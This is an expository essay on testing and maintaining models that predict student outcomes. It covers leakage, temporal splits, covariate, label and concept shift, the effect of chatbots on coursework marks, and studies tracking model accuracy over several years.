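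To measure the effect of leakage, Lê and colleagues deliberately let their models use data from after the prediction date. Without that data, a random forest had an AUC of 0.715 on day 7. Adding later clicks and assignments raised it to 0.967, and adding later assignments alone raised it to 0.962. Boosted trees went from 0.715 to 0.970. The researchers didn't run this experiment on the neural network, but there is no reason to expect it to be unaffected.

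Without leakage, the best AUC rose from 0.740 on day 14 to 0.785 on day 21, 0.806 on day 28 and 0.860 on day 56. So a reader who sees an AUC near 0.97 in the first week of an OULAD course should look for a mistake. The third week brought the largest gain, probably because many first assignments are due around then. The most important feature for boosted trees was total clicks on day 7 and average score by day 56.

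LEAP doesn't account for students who have already left. Its comparison seems to include all 32,593 registrations at every date, even those of students who withdrew before the course began. These students have no clicks, and their outcome is already settled, so a model can rank them easily, but flagging them is useless. Suppose a fifth of the unsuccessful students have already left, and the model ranks all of them above every successful student. If the AUC among the remaining students is 0.75, the overall AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80.

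Shaikhanova and colleagues made the opposite mistake. They write that they removed 10,156 students who withdrew in the first two weeks, but 10,156 is the total number of withdrawals in OULAD, at any point in the course. Their models therefore only had to tell students who failed from students who passed. A university can't exclude all these students on day 14, because it doesn't know who will withdraw in month five. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* correctly keeps students who had registered by its cutoff of day 30 and hadn't yet left, whatever happened to them later.

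Two other mistakes happen during training. The first is resampling the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Developers resample when few students drop out. They copy the records of dropouts, or create artificial ones by blending the records of similar dropouts, until there are about as many dropouts as other students. If they do this before the split, copies of the same student can end up in both training and test data, and the test data contains too large a share of dropouts. In the earlier example, 10% of students failed and 31% of the flags were right. If resampling raised the share of failing students in the test data to 50%, 80% of the same model's flags would appear to be right. Setiawan and colleagues found that many studies don't describe their resampling in enough detail, so readers often can't tell whether this happened.

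The second mistake is to tune on the test data. A neural network has many settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and developers try dozens of combinations. Suppose 40 versions all have a true AUC of 0.80, and chance moves each measured AUC by about 0.01. If these errors are independent, the best of the 40 will score about 0.82, and reporting that score overstates how well the network performs. Developers can avoid this by choosing the settings on a third group of students and using the test group only once. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* did this for a deep knowledge tracing network, choosing its size and learning rate on separate schools or classes before testing it on others.

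### Testing on a later cohort

Even without any of these mistakes, a random split makes the test too easy because it puts students from the same course run in both the training and the test data. These students had the same teachers, deadlines and exams, so the model can learn what failure looked like in that run. When a college uses the model, nobody in the current run has a final result yet. A temporal split reproduces this situation by training on earlier cohorts and testing on a later one.

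Many researchers still use random splits for models that they want to apply to later students. *ouladFormat R package* (2025), which describes software for preparing OULAD, gives an example with a random 70/30 split and then suggests using the resulting classifier to find at-risk students in the next run of the course. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework* also splits randomly, although it calls its method a stratified temporal split. It groups registrations by how long they lasted and randomly picks 30% of each group for the test set, so students from the same course run can be in both the training and test sets.

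*When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) comes closer. It holds out each of 15 entry cohorts in turn and trains on the rest. But for every cohort except the latest, the training data include students who started later, whose data a college wouldn't have when making its predictions.

Splitting data correctly by time is harder when the outcome takes years to observe. Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker (2024), in *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)*, use the example of American ninth-graders, who need four years to graduate. The graduation results of the 2015 ninth-graders are known in 2018, so a school could first use a model trained on them with the ninth-graders of 2019. Testing the model on the 2016 ninth-graders would give too favorable a result, even though they are a later cohort. A proper test therefore needs eight years of data.

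There is limited evidence on how much a random split inflates the score. In the two papers by Lê and colleagues, the best AUC at week four was 0.806 with a random split and 0.735 on the following year's students, but the second paper also used different features, trained a separate model for each course and excluded students who had left before the start. As the calculation above shows, excluding those students could account for much of the gap.

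Esbenshade and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, though without neural networks. They trained logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on ninth-graders from 2006. The AUC was 0.85 to 0.86 on a random 30% of the same cohort, and mostly stayed between 0.80 and 0.87 on later cohorts. So the AUC sometimes drops very little on later students, at least with data pooled from many school districts. In one of the four districts they examined separately, however, it fell quickly.

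Failure rates, like AUC, can change between cohorts. In the study by Shaikhanova and colleagues, 28.6% of the students in the earlier runs failed, compared with 36.1% in the later ones. A random split would have hidden this change by giving both groups a failure rate of about 31%. On the later runs, the boosted trees flagged about 1,280 of the 8,527 students (15%). Of these flags, 84% were right, but the trees missed roughly 2,000 students who failed. These figures exclude students who withdrew.

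The same student can also end up in both the training and test data. This happens easily when the data have one row per student per semester and the developer splits the rows at random. *Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education* (2026) measured the effect on 1,851 students at a Hungarian university. The models used only background facts that stay the same every semester, so later semesters added no new information about a student. With six semesters of data, a random forest still reached an AUC of 1.000 because it had learned to recognize the students. The perfect score disappeared when all of a student's rows were kept on the same side of the split. Across the models tested, splitting the rows at random raised the AUC by between 0.11 and 0.54.

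Removing student numbers doesn't solve this problem. When the data named each student's home town instead of using two broad categories, even logistic regression could partly identify people, and its AUC rose from 0.556 to 0.812. The danger is smaller in OULAD, where at most 12% of registrations are repeats by the same person. But a temporal split alone doesn't remove these repeats, since a student who fails in 2013 may try again in 2014.

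### A near-perfect score

These checks are worth applying to the network that Anido-Rifón describes, which was built on records from the University of Colima in Mexico. Its R² across the five outcomes it predicts is 0.98, meaning its predictions account for 98% of the variation between students. Nothing in the OULAD studies suggests that student behavior is this predictable.

The paper says that it kept the five outcomes separate from the 26 features. But its description of the features includes every outcome except the average assignment score: missing assignments, the procrastination rate, the average exam score and exam accuracy. This may be careless wording, but some of the outcomes can still be worked out from the features. According to the paper's analysis, the most useful features for predicting missing assignments were the numbers of total, ungraded and submitted assignments. If a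 course had ten assignments and a student submitted seven, three are missing. A random forest predicted missing assignments even better than the network, with an R² of 0.997.

The paper checks for leakage by removing seven redundant features. R² was still 0.957, and the paper concludes that the network relies on meaningful signals. However, it gives no cutoff date for collecting features, so the features and outcomes seem to cover the same part of the course. A student's highest and lowest assignment scores are naturally good predictors of the average of those same scores. The 80/20 split also mixes four years of courses, and the 4,230 records come from only 2,823 students, so some students may be in both parts.

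The network may still be useful for describing how a student is doing now. To show that it can predict, the researchers would have to compute the features from, say, the first four weeks of a course and predict how many later assignments the student will miss. They could train it on courses up to 2023 and test it on courses from 2024. The score would almost certainly be much lower, but an instructor could rely on it.

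### What a trustworthy test must state

*Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education* checked eight recent dropout studies. Five clearly stated when the prediction took place, only two clearly defined which students were still enrolled at that point, and none fully met the paper's standard for splitting the data. A college that is considering a model should be able to find the following in the paper or the vendor's documentation:

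- the date of the prediction, and evidence that every feature was available by then
- the exact outcome, including how the test treats withdrawals and transfers
- which students were still enrolled on that date, with nobody removed because of what happened later
- which cohorts the model trained on and which later cohort it faced in the test, with all training outcomes known before that cohort's predictions
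- whether any student appears in both groups
- which data the developers used for tuning and resampling
- the base rate in the test cohort, and how many correct flags, false alarms and missed students the chosen threshold produced
- the score of logistic regression or boosted trees on the same split

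## How changes in students, teaching and grading break a model

Testing a model on a later cohort can show that it has become less accurate, but not why. A college needs to know the reason because some changes leave the model's predictions correct, some require a small adjustment, and some mean the pattern it learned no longer exists.

### Three kinds of shift

Let X be a student's features and Y the outcome, such as failing a course. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and there are two ways to break it down:

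P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y).

P(X) is how common each set of features is, and P(Y) is the base rate of failing. A predictive model estimates P(Y|X), the risk of failing for students with certain features. P(X|Y) is how common those features are among students who fail, or among those who pass.

Lee and colleagues use this formula to define three kinds of shift:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same.
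- In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same.
- In concept shift, which they call concept drift, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) stays the same.

Suppose a course has 1,000 students, and the model's only feature is whether a student missed the first assignment. In the training year, 200 students failed, and 120 of them had missed the assignment. Of the 800 who passed, 80 had missed it. The model learns that the risk is 60% for students who missed the assignment (120 of 200) and 10% for the others (80 of 800). The table shows the training year and three ways the next year could go:

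| | Missed the assignment | Failed the course | Risk if missed | Risk if handed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 200 | 200 | 60% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 400 | 300 | 60% | 10% |
| Label shift | 275 | 350 | 76% | 19% |
| Concept shift | 200 | 200 | 30% | 17.5% |

In the covariate shift example, the university has admitted more students with full-time jobs. Twice as many students miss the assignment, but those who miss it are exactly as likely to fail as before. More students fail overall, and the model's probabilities are still right.

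In the label shift, the new students missed a lot of school, and 35% of them fail. As before, 60% of the failing students and 10% of the passing students miss the assignment. The model's probabilities of failing are now too low, both for students who miss the assignment and for those who don't.

In the concept shift, the instructor has started to drop every student's lowest assignment mark, so students who miss an assignment lose fewer marks. The final exam is also harder, so more of the other students fail. The model is wrong about both groups, but a college that monitored only the total numbers of missed assignments and failures would not notice the change, because both are the same as in the training year.

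The three kinds of shift overlap. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as the table shows, but in a predictable way that can be corrected. Early data can fit more than one kind. If 275 students miss the first assignment, label shift would mean that 350 will fail, while covariate shift would mean about 238. Until the grades are in, nobody can tell from this count alone which shift has occurred.

### Where the shifts come from

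Admission rules and visa limits change who enrolls. In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *Onshore visa switch flags looming downturn for universities* reported that more international students were getting visas from within Australia while the government restricted new arrivals. For a model with "international student" as a feature, a change in the number of these students is covariate shift. But students who already live in the country have probably had more time to adjust to its language and teaching. If so, the same feature now goes with a lower risk, which is concept shift. This happens often, because a change in anything the model has no feature for can look like a change in P(Y|X).

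Reordering a curriculum has a similar double effect on knowledge tracing. Suppose a school starts teaching decimals before fractions. A network trained on the old order now gets answer sequences it has never seen, which is covariate shift. It may also have learned that trouble with decimals is a bad sign in students who have already practised fractions, and this may not hold for students who haven't.

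On the platform that Lee and colleagues studied, the base rate of wrong answers rose from 27.2% in 2019–20 to 34.0% in 2023–24. It's hard to say why. The number of students in the data grew from 228,207 in the first year to 437,500 in the second, then fell to 50,896 in the last, and the schools that stopped using the platform were probably not a random selection. The questions that teachers assigned may also have changed.

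A new learning platform can change the meaning of features even when students behave as before. The toy feed-forward network in the previous section gives a 35% risk to a student with average clicks who handed in the first assignment. Suppose the average in the training year was 400 clicks, with a standard deviation of 200, and the new platform records half as many clicks for the same work. The same student now has 200 clicks, one standard deviation below the training average, and the predicted risk rises to 54%. At a threshold of 50%, the system would flag an average student. The developer could fix this by recalculating the average from the current students, but that would also hide a real drop in activity.

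Instructors can cause the same problem even when the software stays the same. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modelability as a Strategy for Improving the Generalizability and Scalability*, give the example of discussion boards. The number of visits may predict grades in a course that requires discussion, but it doesn't have the same predictive value where discussion is optional, since students who take part voluntarily may have other motives.

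Changes in grading can change the label a model is trained to predict. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) describes a linear algebra course at Wenzhou-Kean University in China whose final exam tested mainly computation in spring 2025 and mainly concepts in the fall. Average homework marks were above 90 in every class in both semesters. Class averages on the final were between 58 and 79 in the spring and between 49 and 51 in the fall. A model trained on the spring classes would have predicted scores that were far too high for the fall classes, even if the students had been equally good.

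In a pandemic year, nearly all of these changes happen at once. England cancelled its school exams in 2020 and had to award grades by other means. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a large public university in the American Midwest where, during the pandemic, most courses moved online, relied more on unsupervised work and probably graded more leniently. For fall 2020, the university by default replaced low grades with the entry "No Record COVID". Training data from that term would contain too few failures. A model's input features would be wrong in later years too, because a first-year GPA that leaves out the low grades makes weak students look average.

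It's also unclear when such a year ends. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no clear boundary between the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they did every calculation twice, once assuming the pandemic's effects had vanished after 2022 and once assuming they had persisted in full. Xu and colleagues warn that patterns from the pandemic may be temporary and need retesting in more stable times. A college that drops the pandemic cohorts from its training data avoids any temporary patterns but loses several years of student data.

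### When other applicants change the outcome

P(Y|X) can change even when nobody changes a rule. Suppose a school admits the 100 applicants with the best grades, and the lowest average admitted last year was 87, so an applicant with an 88 would have gotten in. If 20 more applicants with higher averages apply this year, an applicant with an 88 may be rejected. A model trained on last year's decisions can't account for this because its features describe only one applicant at a time.

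Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) measured this effect in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, using data on 58,500 students who applied to New York City high schools in 2021 and 57,331 who applied in 2022. The real admission rules may have changed between the two years, so they used a simulator that applied the 2022 rules to both. It reproduced 98.8% of the actual 2022 decisions. For each of 199 school programs, they trained a logistic regression model on the 2021 applicants and their simulated results. They then replaced more and more of these applicants with 2022 applicants and tested the model on each mixture.

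Under the rules that New York schools use, the models became less accurate as the mix of applicants changed. Accuracy fell even for the 2021 applicants, on whom the models had trained, because new competitors changed who got in. The researchers had deliberately made the task easy by tailoring the features and making sure the models learned the training data almost perfectly. They also kept the selection rules fixed, so the drop in accuracy came from the change in applicants.

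How far accuracy fell depended on the type of rule. It barely fell in programs that ranked all applicants in a single list. Dong and colleagues had the model admit its top-ranked applicants until the program was full, which corrects for a higher cutoff. That correction isn't enough for a program with several lists. If a program fills half its places by English scores and half by math scores, a newcomer strong in English displaces a different student than one strong in math. New York programs use up to six lists. Accuracy fell more in programs with more lists, although the difference between three and six was small.

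Since the 2024–25 application year, New York has given families estimates of their chances from a tool that simulates the published rules instead of learning from past decisions. A college usually can't do this for course results, because no published rule determines who will fail. But if an instructor grades on a curve and always fails the weakest 15%, a student's result depends on the rest of the class, just as an applicant's chances at a school depend on the other applicants.

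### Chatbots and coursework marks

Generative AI could be causing a concept shift in many courses. Suppose 10% of students with a homework average above 90 used to fail the exam. Now 30% of the students with that average had a chatbot do the work, and half of them fail, while the rest still fail at the old rate. The group's failure rate is now 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%, but a model trained on earlier cohorts still predicts 10%. It will also miss most of the chatbot users who fail, because their coursework looks excellent.

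Several measurements from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this account, though none proves it. Wang and colleagues compared homework with supervised exams in 11 mathematics classes in 2025. They used rank correlations, which are 1 if both marks put the students in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between homework and the final exam ranged from −0.18 to 0.55, with a median of 0.39. The median correlation between the supervised midterm and the final was 0.58, and the midterm predicted the final better than homework did in nine of the 11 classes.

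The paper describes a "collapse" of the link between homework and exams in the more advanced courses, but it has no data from before chatbots for comparison. Most classes had only 25 to 30 students, and chance alone easily moves a correlation by 0.2 in a class that size. The homework marks were also so high that they hardly distinguished between students. In one class the average was 99.7, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Marks like these give a model very little information, whatever the cause.

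*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) examines a more extreme case, a class of 59 students suspected of using AI on their midterm. 54 students scored above 90 on the midterm. On the final, the same students scored from 0 to 95, and the correlation between the two marks was 0.06. The class became known because its marks were so strange, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

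Of these measurements, only the one in *Argus* (2026) covers several years. The paper describes a tool that scores homework for signs of chatbot use. In spring 2020, before ChatGPT existed, students whose homework scored higher did slightly better in exams (a correlation of 0.16). In spring 2022 and 2023 there was almost no relationship. By spring 2026, the correlation was about −0.52 for both midterms and −0.31 for the final. This suggests that exam results now correlate with something that models trained a few years ago have no feature for. It doesn't show that chatbots made students worse at exams, since weaker students may use them more, and it doesn't measure homework marks.

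One smaller result points the other way. In a computing course with an open AI policy, *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) found no meaningful linear relationship between how much students said they used AI and their scores on assignments, in-person quizzes or the whole course. Students may not have reported their use accurately. The course also gave a written quiz about the first take-home assignment after it was due, which gave students a reason to understand what they handed in.

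The largest study, by Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, found little change in course grades. It covered 138,386 students from fall 2016 to fall 2025. The researchers used syllabi to work out how much of each course's grade came from unsupervised work that students could do with AI. If chatbots were inflating grades, grades should have risen more after 2022 in courses with more of this work. The researchers found no robust increase and could rule out an average effect above 0.11 points on the four-point grade scale. They also found no significant change in failures or withdrawals. Students' pre-college test scores still predicted their grades in these courses about as well as before.

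Two earlier studies reviewed by Zumel Dumlao and colleagues did find higher grades. Hausman and colleagues estimated that, in courses at an Israeli university graded mostly on take-home work, grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 and fewer students failed. At a public university in Texas, Chirikov estimated a rise of 0.12 grade points for a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks, compared with one that had none. When the three studies' estimates are put on a common scale, most of the differences between them could be due to chance.

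These results don't contradict those from the mathematics classes, because the two concern different relationships. Coursework marks count toward the course grade, so they will keep predicting it even if a chatbot did the work. A model that predicts course grades can therefore stay accurate while the grades become a worse measure of what students know. A model that uses homework to predict a supervised exam can lose accuracy, because the homework marks aren't part of the exam score. Instructors' reactions can cause a further shift by changing how grades are determined. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found that courses were moving back toward the kinds of assessment they had used before the pandemic, with less unsupervised work.

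In Australia, the same question has become a public argument about dropout. The country has been celebrating record success rates and record low attrition, the share of domestic first-year students who don't return the next year. Times Higher Education's *AI use ‘ignored’ as Australia lauds surging success rates* (2026) reported in November that insiders suspect these figures reflect large numbers of undergraduates handing over their learning to chatbots.

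Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. In *New report highlights need to take a deeper look at university retention*, the Australian Centre for Student Equity and Success (ACSES) reported that more students in all key equity groups returned after their first year in 2024, though students outside these groups still had markedly higher retention. But Times Higher Education's *Australian school leavers embrace higher education* (2026) reported that growing numbers of school leavers had helped raise enrollment to a record 1.75 million in 2025, up 4.7% from the year before. If students who come straight from school drop out less often than older ones, this change in intake would lower attrition even if chatbots had no effect.

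National totals can't show whether chatbots are the main cause of the fall in attrition. If they are, attrition should have fallen most in courses with a lot of unsupervised work, and Australian universities could check this with their own syllabi, as the American study did. Dropout models trained on earlier Australian cohorts probably overestimate the risk now, but whether a simple correction is enough depends on why fewer students are leaving.

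### Correcting for a new failure rate

Label shift has a simple correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of failing are the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing. For a student with features x,

P(fail|x) / P(pass|x) = [P(x|fail) / P(x|pass)] × [P(fail) / P(pass)].

Under label shift, the first factor on the right stays the same because it depends only on P(X|Y). The second factor depends only on the base rate. To update a prediction, the college divides the predicted odds by the old base-rate odds and multiplies by the new ones.

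Suppose a model was trained on a cohort in which 20% failed, and 35% of the new cohort will fail. The odds of failing were 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 in the old cohort and are 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 in the new one, which is 2.15 times as high. A student with a score of 0.30 has odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying these by 2.15 gives corrected odds of 0.92, or a risk of 0.92/1.92 = 48% instead of 30%. If the college flags everyone with a risk of at least 40%, the uncorrected model would miss this student.

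In a neural network, this requires changing only the final unit's bias. If z is the final unit's sum, the odds are e^z, so multiplying the odds by 2.15 is the same as adding 0.77 to z.

The correction only works if the original scores were calibrated and the college knows the new failure rate. The college can estimate that rate early if it's sure that only label shift has occurred. In the example with the missed assignment, 60% of failing students and 10% of passing students miss it. If b is the new failure rate, the share of all students who miss it is 0.6b + 0.1(1 − b). If that share is 27.5%, b is 35%. But if the cause is covariate shift, this estimate is much too high, and the correction would worsen a model that was still right.

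Adjusting predictions for a new base rate cannot fix a model after a concept shift. In the earlier table, the true risk fell from 60% to 30% for students who missed the assignment and rose from 10% to 17.5% for the others. The adjustment moves every student's odds in the same direction, so it cannot lower the first group's predictions while raising the second's. In that example the overall failure rate stayed at 20%, so the formula would not have changed any predictions.

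The correction can even make the predictions worse. Suppose the failure rate rises to 35%, but the relationship between missing the assignment and failing also changes, so that students who missed it now have a 40% risk and the others about 34%. The model's score for the first group is 60%, which is already too high, and the correction raises it to 76%. The correction also can't change the order of the students, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. If chatbots have moved some students who will fail from the bottom of the homework ranking to the top, the model needs recent students' results to learn the new relationship.

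### When help changes the training data

Results from recent students can also mislead a model if the college has acted on the model's predictions. Suppose 100 students miss the first assignment, and 60 of them would fail without help. The model gives them all a 60% risk, the college flags everyone above 50%, and all 100 get tutoring. The tutoring halves the number of failures, from 60 to 30.

Of the 100 students the model flagged, 30 failed, 40 would have passed anyway, and 30 passed because of the tutoring. If all 70 who passed are counted as false alarms, the model looks less accurate than it is, and it looks worse the more students the tutoring helps.

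A bigger problem arises when the developer retrains the model. The 30 students who passed because of tutoring enter the training data as students who missed an assignment and passed, just like those who would have passed without help. A model trained on that year alone estimates that students who miss the assignment have a 30% risk of failing. It no longer flags such students, they get no tutoring, and the next year 60 out of 100 fail. Retraining on that year's data brings the estimate back to 60%, and the cycle starts again. Combining the tutored year with an equally large untutored one doesn't solve this, because the average risk of 45% is still below the threshold.

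The college caused this concept shift itself. It should at least record who received help, what kind and when, so that the developer can add this information to the network's inputs and estimate the risk each student would face without tutoring. But if every flagged student got tutoring, the recent data contain no similar students who went without it, and the estimate has to come from older cohorts or extrapolation. Some flagged students will have ignored the advisor's email, but they probably differ from those who answered it in ways that also affect whether they pass.

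## What studies over several years have measured

A college that leaves its model unchanged needs to know how fast the predictions get worse. Researchers measure this by testing the same model on several later cohorts. The most detailed results for neural networks come from a single math tutoring program.

### Five school years on one platform

Lee and colleagues used answers from the school years 2019–20 to 2023–24. The answers came from ASSISTments, according to a shorter account by Lee and Heffernan (2025), *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing*. The researchers left out the summer months, questions that a computer can't grade, and problem sets that teachers had assigned fewer than 100 times over the five years.

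Some years had far more data than others, so the researchers drew ten random samples of 50,000 assignments from each year. An assignment is one student's work on one problem set. The researchers trained each model on one sample, then tested it on the other nine from the same year and on a sample from every later year.

Two of the five models were simple: Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) with forgetting, and performance factors analysis, a logistic regression that counts a student's right and wrong answers on each skill. The other three were deep knowledge tracing (DKT) and two versions of the attention network SAKT, one given skills and one given question numbers. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's AUC, which gives these values:

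| Model | AUC in the training year | Loss per year | AUC after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKT with forgetting | 0.842 | 0.010 | 0.802 |
| Performance factors analysis | 0.729 | 0.015 | 0.669 |
| DKT | 0.743 | 0.020 | 0.664 |
| SAKT, given skills | 0.879 | 0.028 | 0.767 |
| SAKT, given questions | 0.921 | 0.049 | 0.725 |

The question-level SAKT starts 0.079 ahead of BKT, but its lead shrinks by 0.039 a year, so it disappears after 0.079/0.039 = 2.0 years. The skill-level version starts 0.037 ahead and loses its lead after 2.1 years. On these numbers, an attention network is the better choice for a platform that retrains every summer, and BKT is better for one that will leave its model alone for four years.

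The figure of two years is only approximate, because a straight line fits the question-level network's AUC badly. Lee and Heffernan's graph shows the measured AUC falling from 0.95 to 0.77, with a very sharp drop in the first year. Both values are above the fitted line, so the values between them were probably below it, and BKT may have caught up in less than two years. BKT's AUC had almost stopped falling after three or four years.

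The network's probabilities also got worse. On the fitted line, its log loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to what happened, starts at 0.31 and rises by 0.086 a year, reaching 0.66 after four years. Students answered 66% of questions correctly in 2023–24, and predicting 66% for every answer would have given a log loss of 0.64. The old network could still rank answers fairly well, but its probabilities were no better than that constant guess. BKT's log loss was about 0.50 by then.

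In the starting scores, BKT beats DKT by 0.10, which didn't happen in any of the comparisons described earlier, and SAKT is far ahead of DKT, the reverse of what Gervet and colleagues found. DKT may have had too little data. Each sample contains only about 310,000 to 640,000 answers, and in Gervet and colleagues' experiment DKT needed about a million to outperform logistic regression.

SAKT's high scores are harder to explain. The training and test samples from the same year may have overlapped. Ten non-overlapping samples of 50,000 would use up almost all of the 519,700 assignments from 2023–24. If the researchers drew each sample independently, about one in ten assignments in that year's test samples was also in the training sample. A network with 12.4 million parameters could partly memorize those answers. It would lose this advantage when tested on another year's students, and the drop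 would look like aging even if the students had not changed.

### Does attention make a model age faster?

Lee and colleagues attribute the fast decline to attention. They point out that size alone can't explain it, because DKT has almost three times as many parameters as the skill-level SAKT but lost less AUC. Attention can pick up connections between answers that are far apart. They think these connections depend on things like the order in which schools teach skills, and so no longer hold when the curriculum changes. DKT and BKT rely more on recent answers.

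This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, partly because the models started with different scores. DKT started at 0.743, closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so its score had less room to fall. Each year DKT lost 8% of its margin over guessing, and the skill-level SAKT lost 7%. By this measure, the attention network declined no faster than the recurrent one.

Most of the histories were also too short for a network to learn much from how a student did two months earlier. In 2020–21, a sample of 50,000 assignments came from a population of 437,500 students, or about one assignment for every nine students. Most students in the sample probably appeared with a single assignment of about 13 answers.

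New questions could explain much of the difference between the two versions of SAKT, which use the same attention mechanism. When teachers start assigning a question that wasn't in the training sample, only the skill-level network has relevant training data. This would also fit the timing, because the question-level network's performance fell most in its first year and then declined at about the same rate as the skill-level network's. Removing rarely assigned problem sets reduced the problem of new questions but didn't eliminate it.

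The effect of a model's age also can't be separated from the effect of the particular years compared. Only models trained in 2019–20 could be tested four years later, so every four-year result compares students from the year the pandemic began with those of 2023–24, when the platform had lost most of its users. The four-year drop in performance might be much smaller between two ordinary school years if the same schools took part in both.

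The study included only one recurrent network, DKT, and only one attention network, SAKT. A better test would include AKT, the attention network that gives older answers less weight. If long-range patterns are the problem, AKT's predictions should worsen more slowly over time than SAKT's. The researchers could also score the question-level network separately on questions it had seen in training. They have released their samples, so others could run both tests.

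### A detector after 16 years

Models without attention can also become less accurate over time. *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (Levin, Baker and colleagues, 2022) studied detectors of "gaming the system", which means getting through a tutoring program by guessing rapidly or asking for hints until the program gives the answer. These detectors need people to read and label short extracts from the answer logs, so developers rarely update the detectors.

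The researchers trained four kinds of model on 18,737 labeled extracts from 2005 and tested them on 594 extracts from the same company's math tutor in 2021. They also trained new models on the 2021 extracts, testing them on students left out of the training data. The table shows the AUCs:

| Model | Trained on 2005, tested on 2005 | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 | Trained on 2021, tested on 2021 |
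|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.716 | 0.738 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.509 | 0.929 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.398 | 0.879 |
| Boosted trees | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.921 |

The single decision tree, the oldest and simplest method, still worked after 16 years. The random forest no longer did better than guessing, and the other two methods did worse. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.333, which means that given one student with the outcome being predicted and one without it, they gave the higher score to the student without it about two times out of three.

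Changes to the software are a likely reason. In 2005, asking for a hint lowered a student's estimated mastery as much as a wrong answer did. By 2021, only the last hint, which reveals the answer, had this effect. The tutor could also recognize a larger number of common mistakes, so the same wrong answer could fall into a different category than before. The old boosted trees depended heavily on these categories, while the decision tree also used other features. But Levin and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the software from changes in the students.

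Only 31 of the 2021 extracts showed gaming, so each old model's AUC on the 2021 data could easily be off by 0.1. The decision tree's advantage is larger than that, but its apparent decline from 0.736 to 0.716 could be chance.

The old decision tree reached 0.716 on the 2021 data, but a random forest trained on fewer than 600 new extracts reached 0.929, so the study doesn't show that a college or company should prefer simple models. Simplicity matters most when nobody will collect new labels.

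### When older data make predictions worse

A college that retrains its model every year still has to decide how many past cohorts to include. To study this, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) began with a simulation in *When the Past Misleads*. They generated 50 periods with 5,000 artificial people each, and trained logistic regression on a growing number of past periods to predict outcomes in the latest one.

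With no shift, adding data from older periods helped a little at first and then made no difference. Covariate shift, a change in the features alone, did no harm. Under concept shift, where the link between features and outcomes changes, AUC was stable at first and then fell steadily as the researchers added older data. When both shifts occurred together, AUC also fell, but less.

The simulation's design partly determines the result for covariate shift. The simulated outcomes follow a logistic formula, which logistic regression can learn from people with any mix of features. A model fitted to real data only approximates the relationship between features and outcomes, so it can fit last decade's typical student well and this year's badly even if that relationship hasn't changed.

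Adding older data to a model's training set can first reduce its error and then increase it. Suppose 400 students a year miss the first assignment, and their risk of failing, now about 30%, has been moving in one direction by one percentage point a year. A model trained on the last k years estimates the average risk over those years, which differs from the current risk by (k + 1)/2 points. Chance adds an error of about 2.3/√k points. The typical combined error, the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, is 2.5 points with one year of data, 2.2 with two and 5.5 with ten.

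If only 50 students a year miss the assignment, chance matters more, and the typical error is 6.6 points with one year of data, 4.1 with four and 5.9 with ten. A small college may therefore need more years of data than a large one, even if its students are changing just as fast.

Yao and colleagues then used records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. They predicted whether first-year students would re-enroll at the same college the next fall. For each college, they trained first on the 2020 entrants, then added earlier years one at a time, testing each version on the 2021 entrants. The paper's main text doesn't name the type of model used on these records, so the results can't be taken as evidence about neural networks.

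As the researchers added older cohorts, AUC hardly changed at some colleges, improved slowly but steadily at others, and rose and then fell at the rest, as in the calculation above. So no single number of years is right for every college, and the researchers didn't find a way to predict when adding older cohorts would start to lower AUC.

They also tried to link these changes to concept shift. They used the outcomes of similar students to estimate each student's chance of returning, once with the training data and once with the 2021 data, and measured how much the two estimates differed. Then they removed the part of the difference that covariate shift could explain.

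Across all colleges together, neither kind of shift had a statistically significant main effect on AUC. The researchers then divided the training sets into three groups by size, and in the largest third, more concept shift went with a lower AUC (p = 0.003). This makes sense, because chance variation can hide the effect of a shift in small training sets. But the researchers looked for this pattern after the overall analysis had found no significant effect. The data points also aren't independent, since for each college, the longer training sets contain the shorter ones and every model was tested on the same 2021 students.

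In Yao and colleagues' larger training sets, the interaction between the two kinds of shift was positive, which means that concept shift did less harm where covariate shift was greater. The simulation with both shifts had shown the same thing. Yao and colleagues write that the shifts can make each other's effects worse, but these results suggest the opposite.

### Unequal shift and unequal accuracy

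The relationship between features and outcomes may change for some students and stay the same for others. In a two-group version of the simulation, Yao and colleagues changed this relationship for only one group. As they added older data, AUC fell in that group and rose slightly in the other, because the model's weights moved toward the stable group's pattern. When only the features of one group changed, the difference in AUC between the groups stayed the same.

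For the community colleges, the researchers divided students into four groups by gender and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority (Black, Hispanic or American Indian). They compared the largest difference in AUC between any two groups with the largest difference in concept shift. When the difference in concept shift was 0.1 larger, the difference in AUC was 0.056 larger on average (p = 0.002). Differences in covariate shift had no clear effect.

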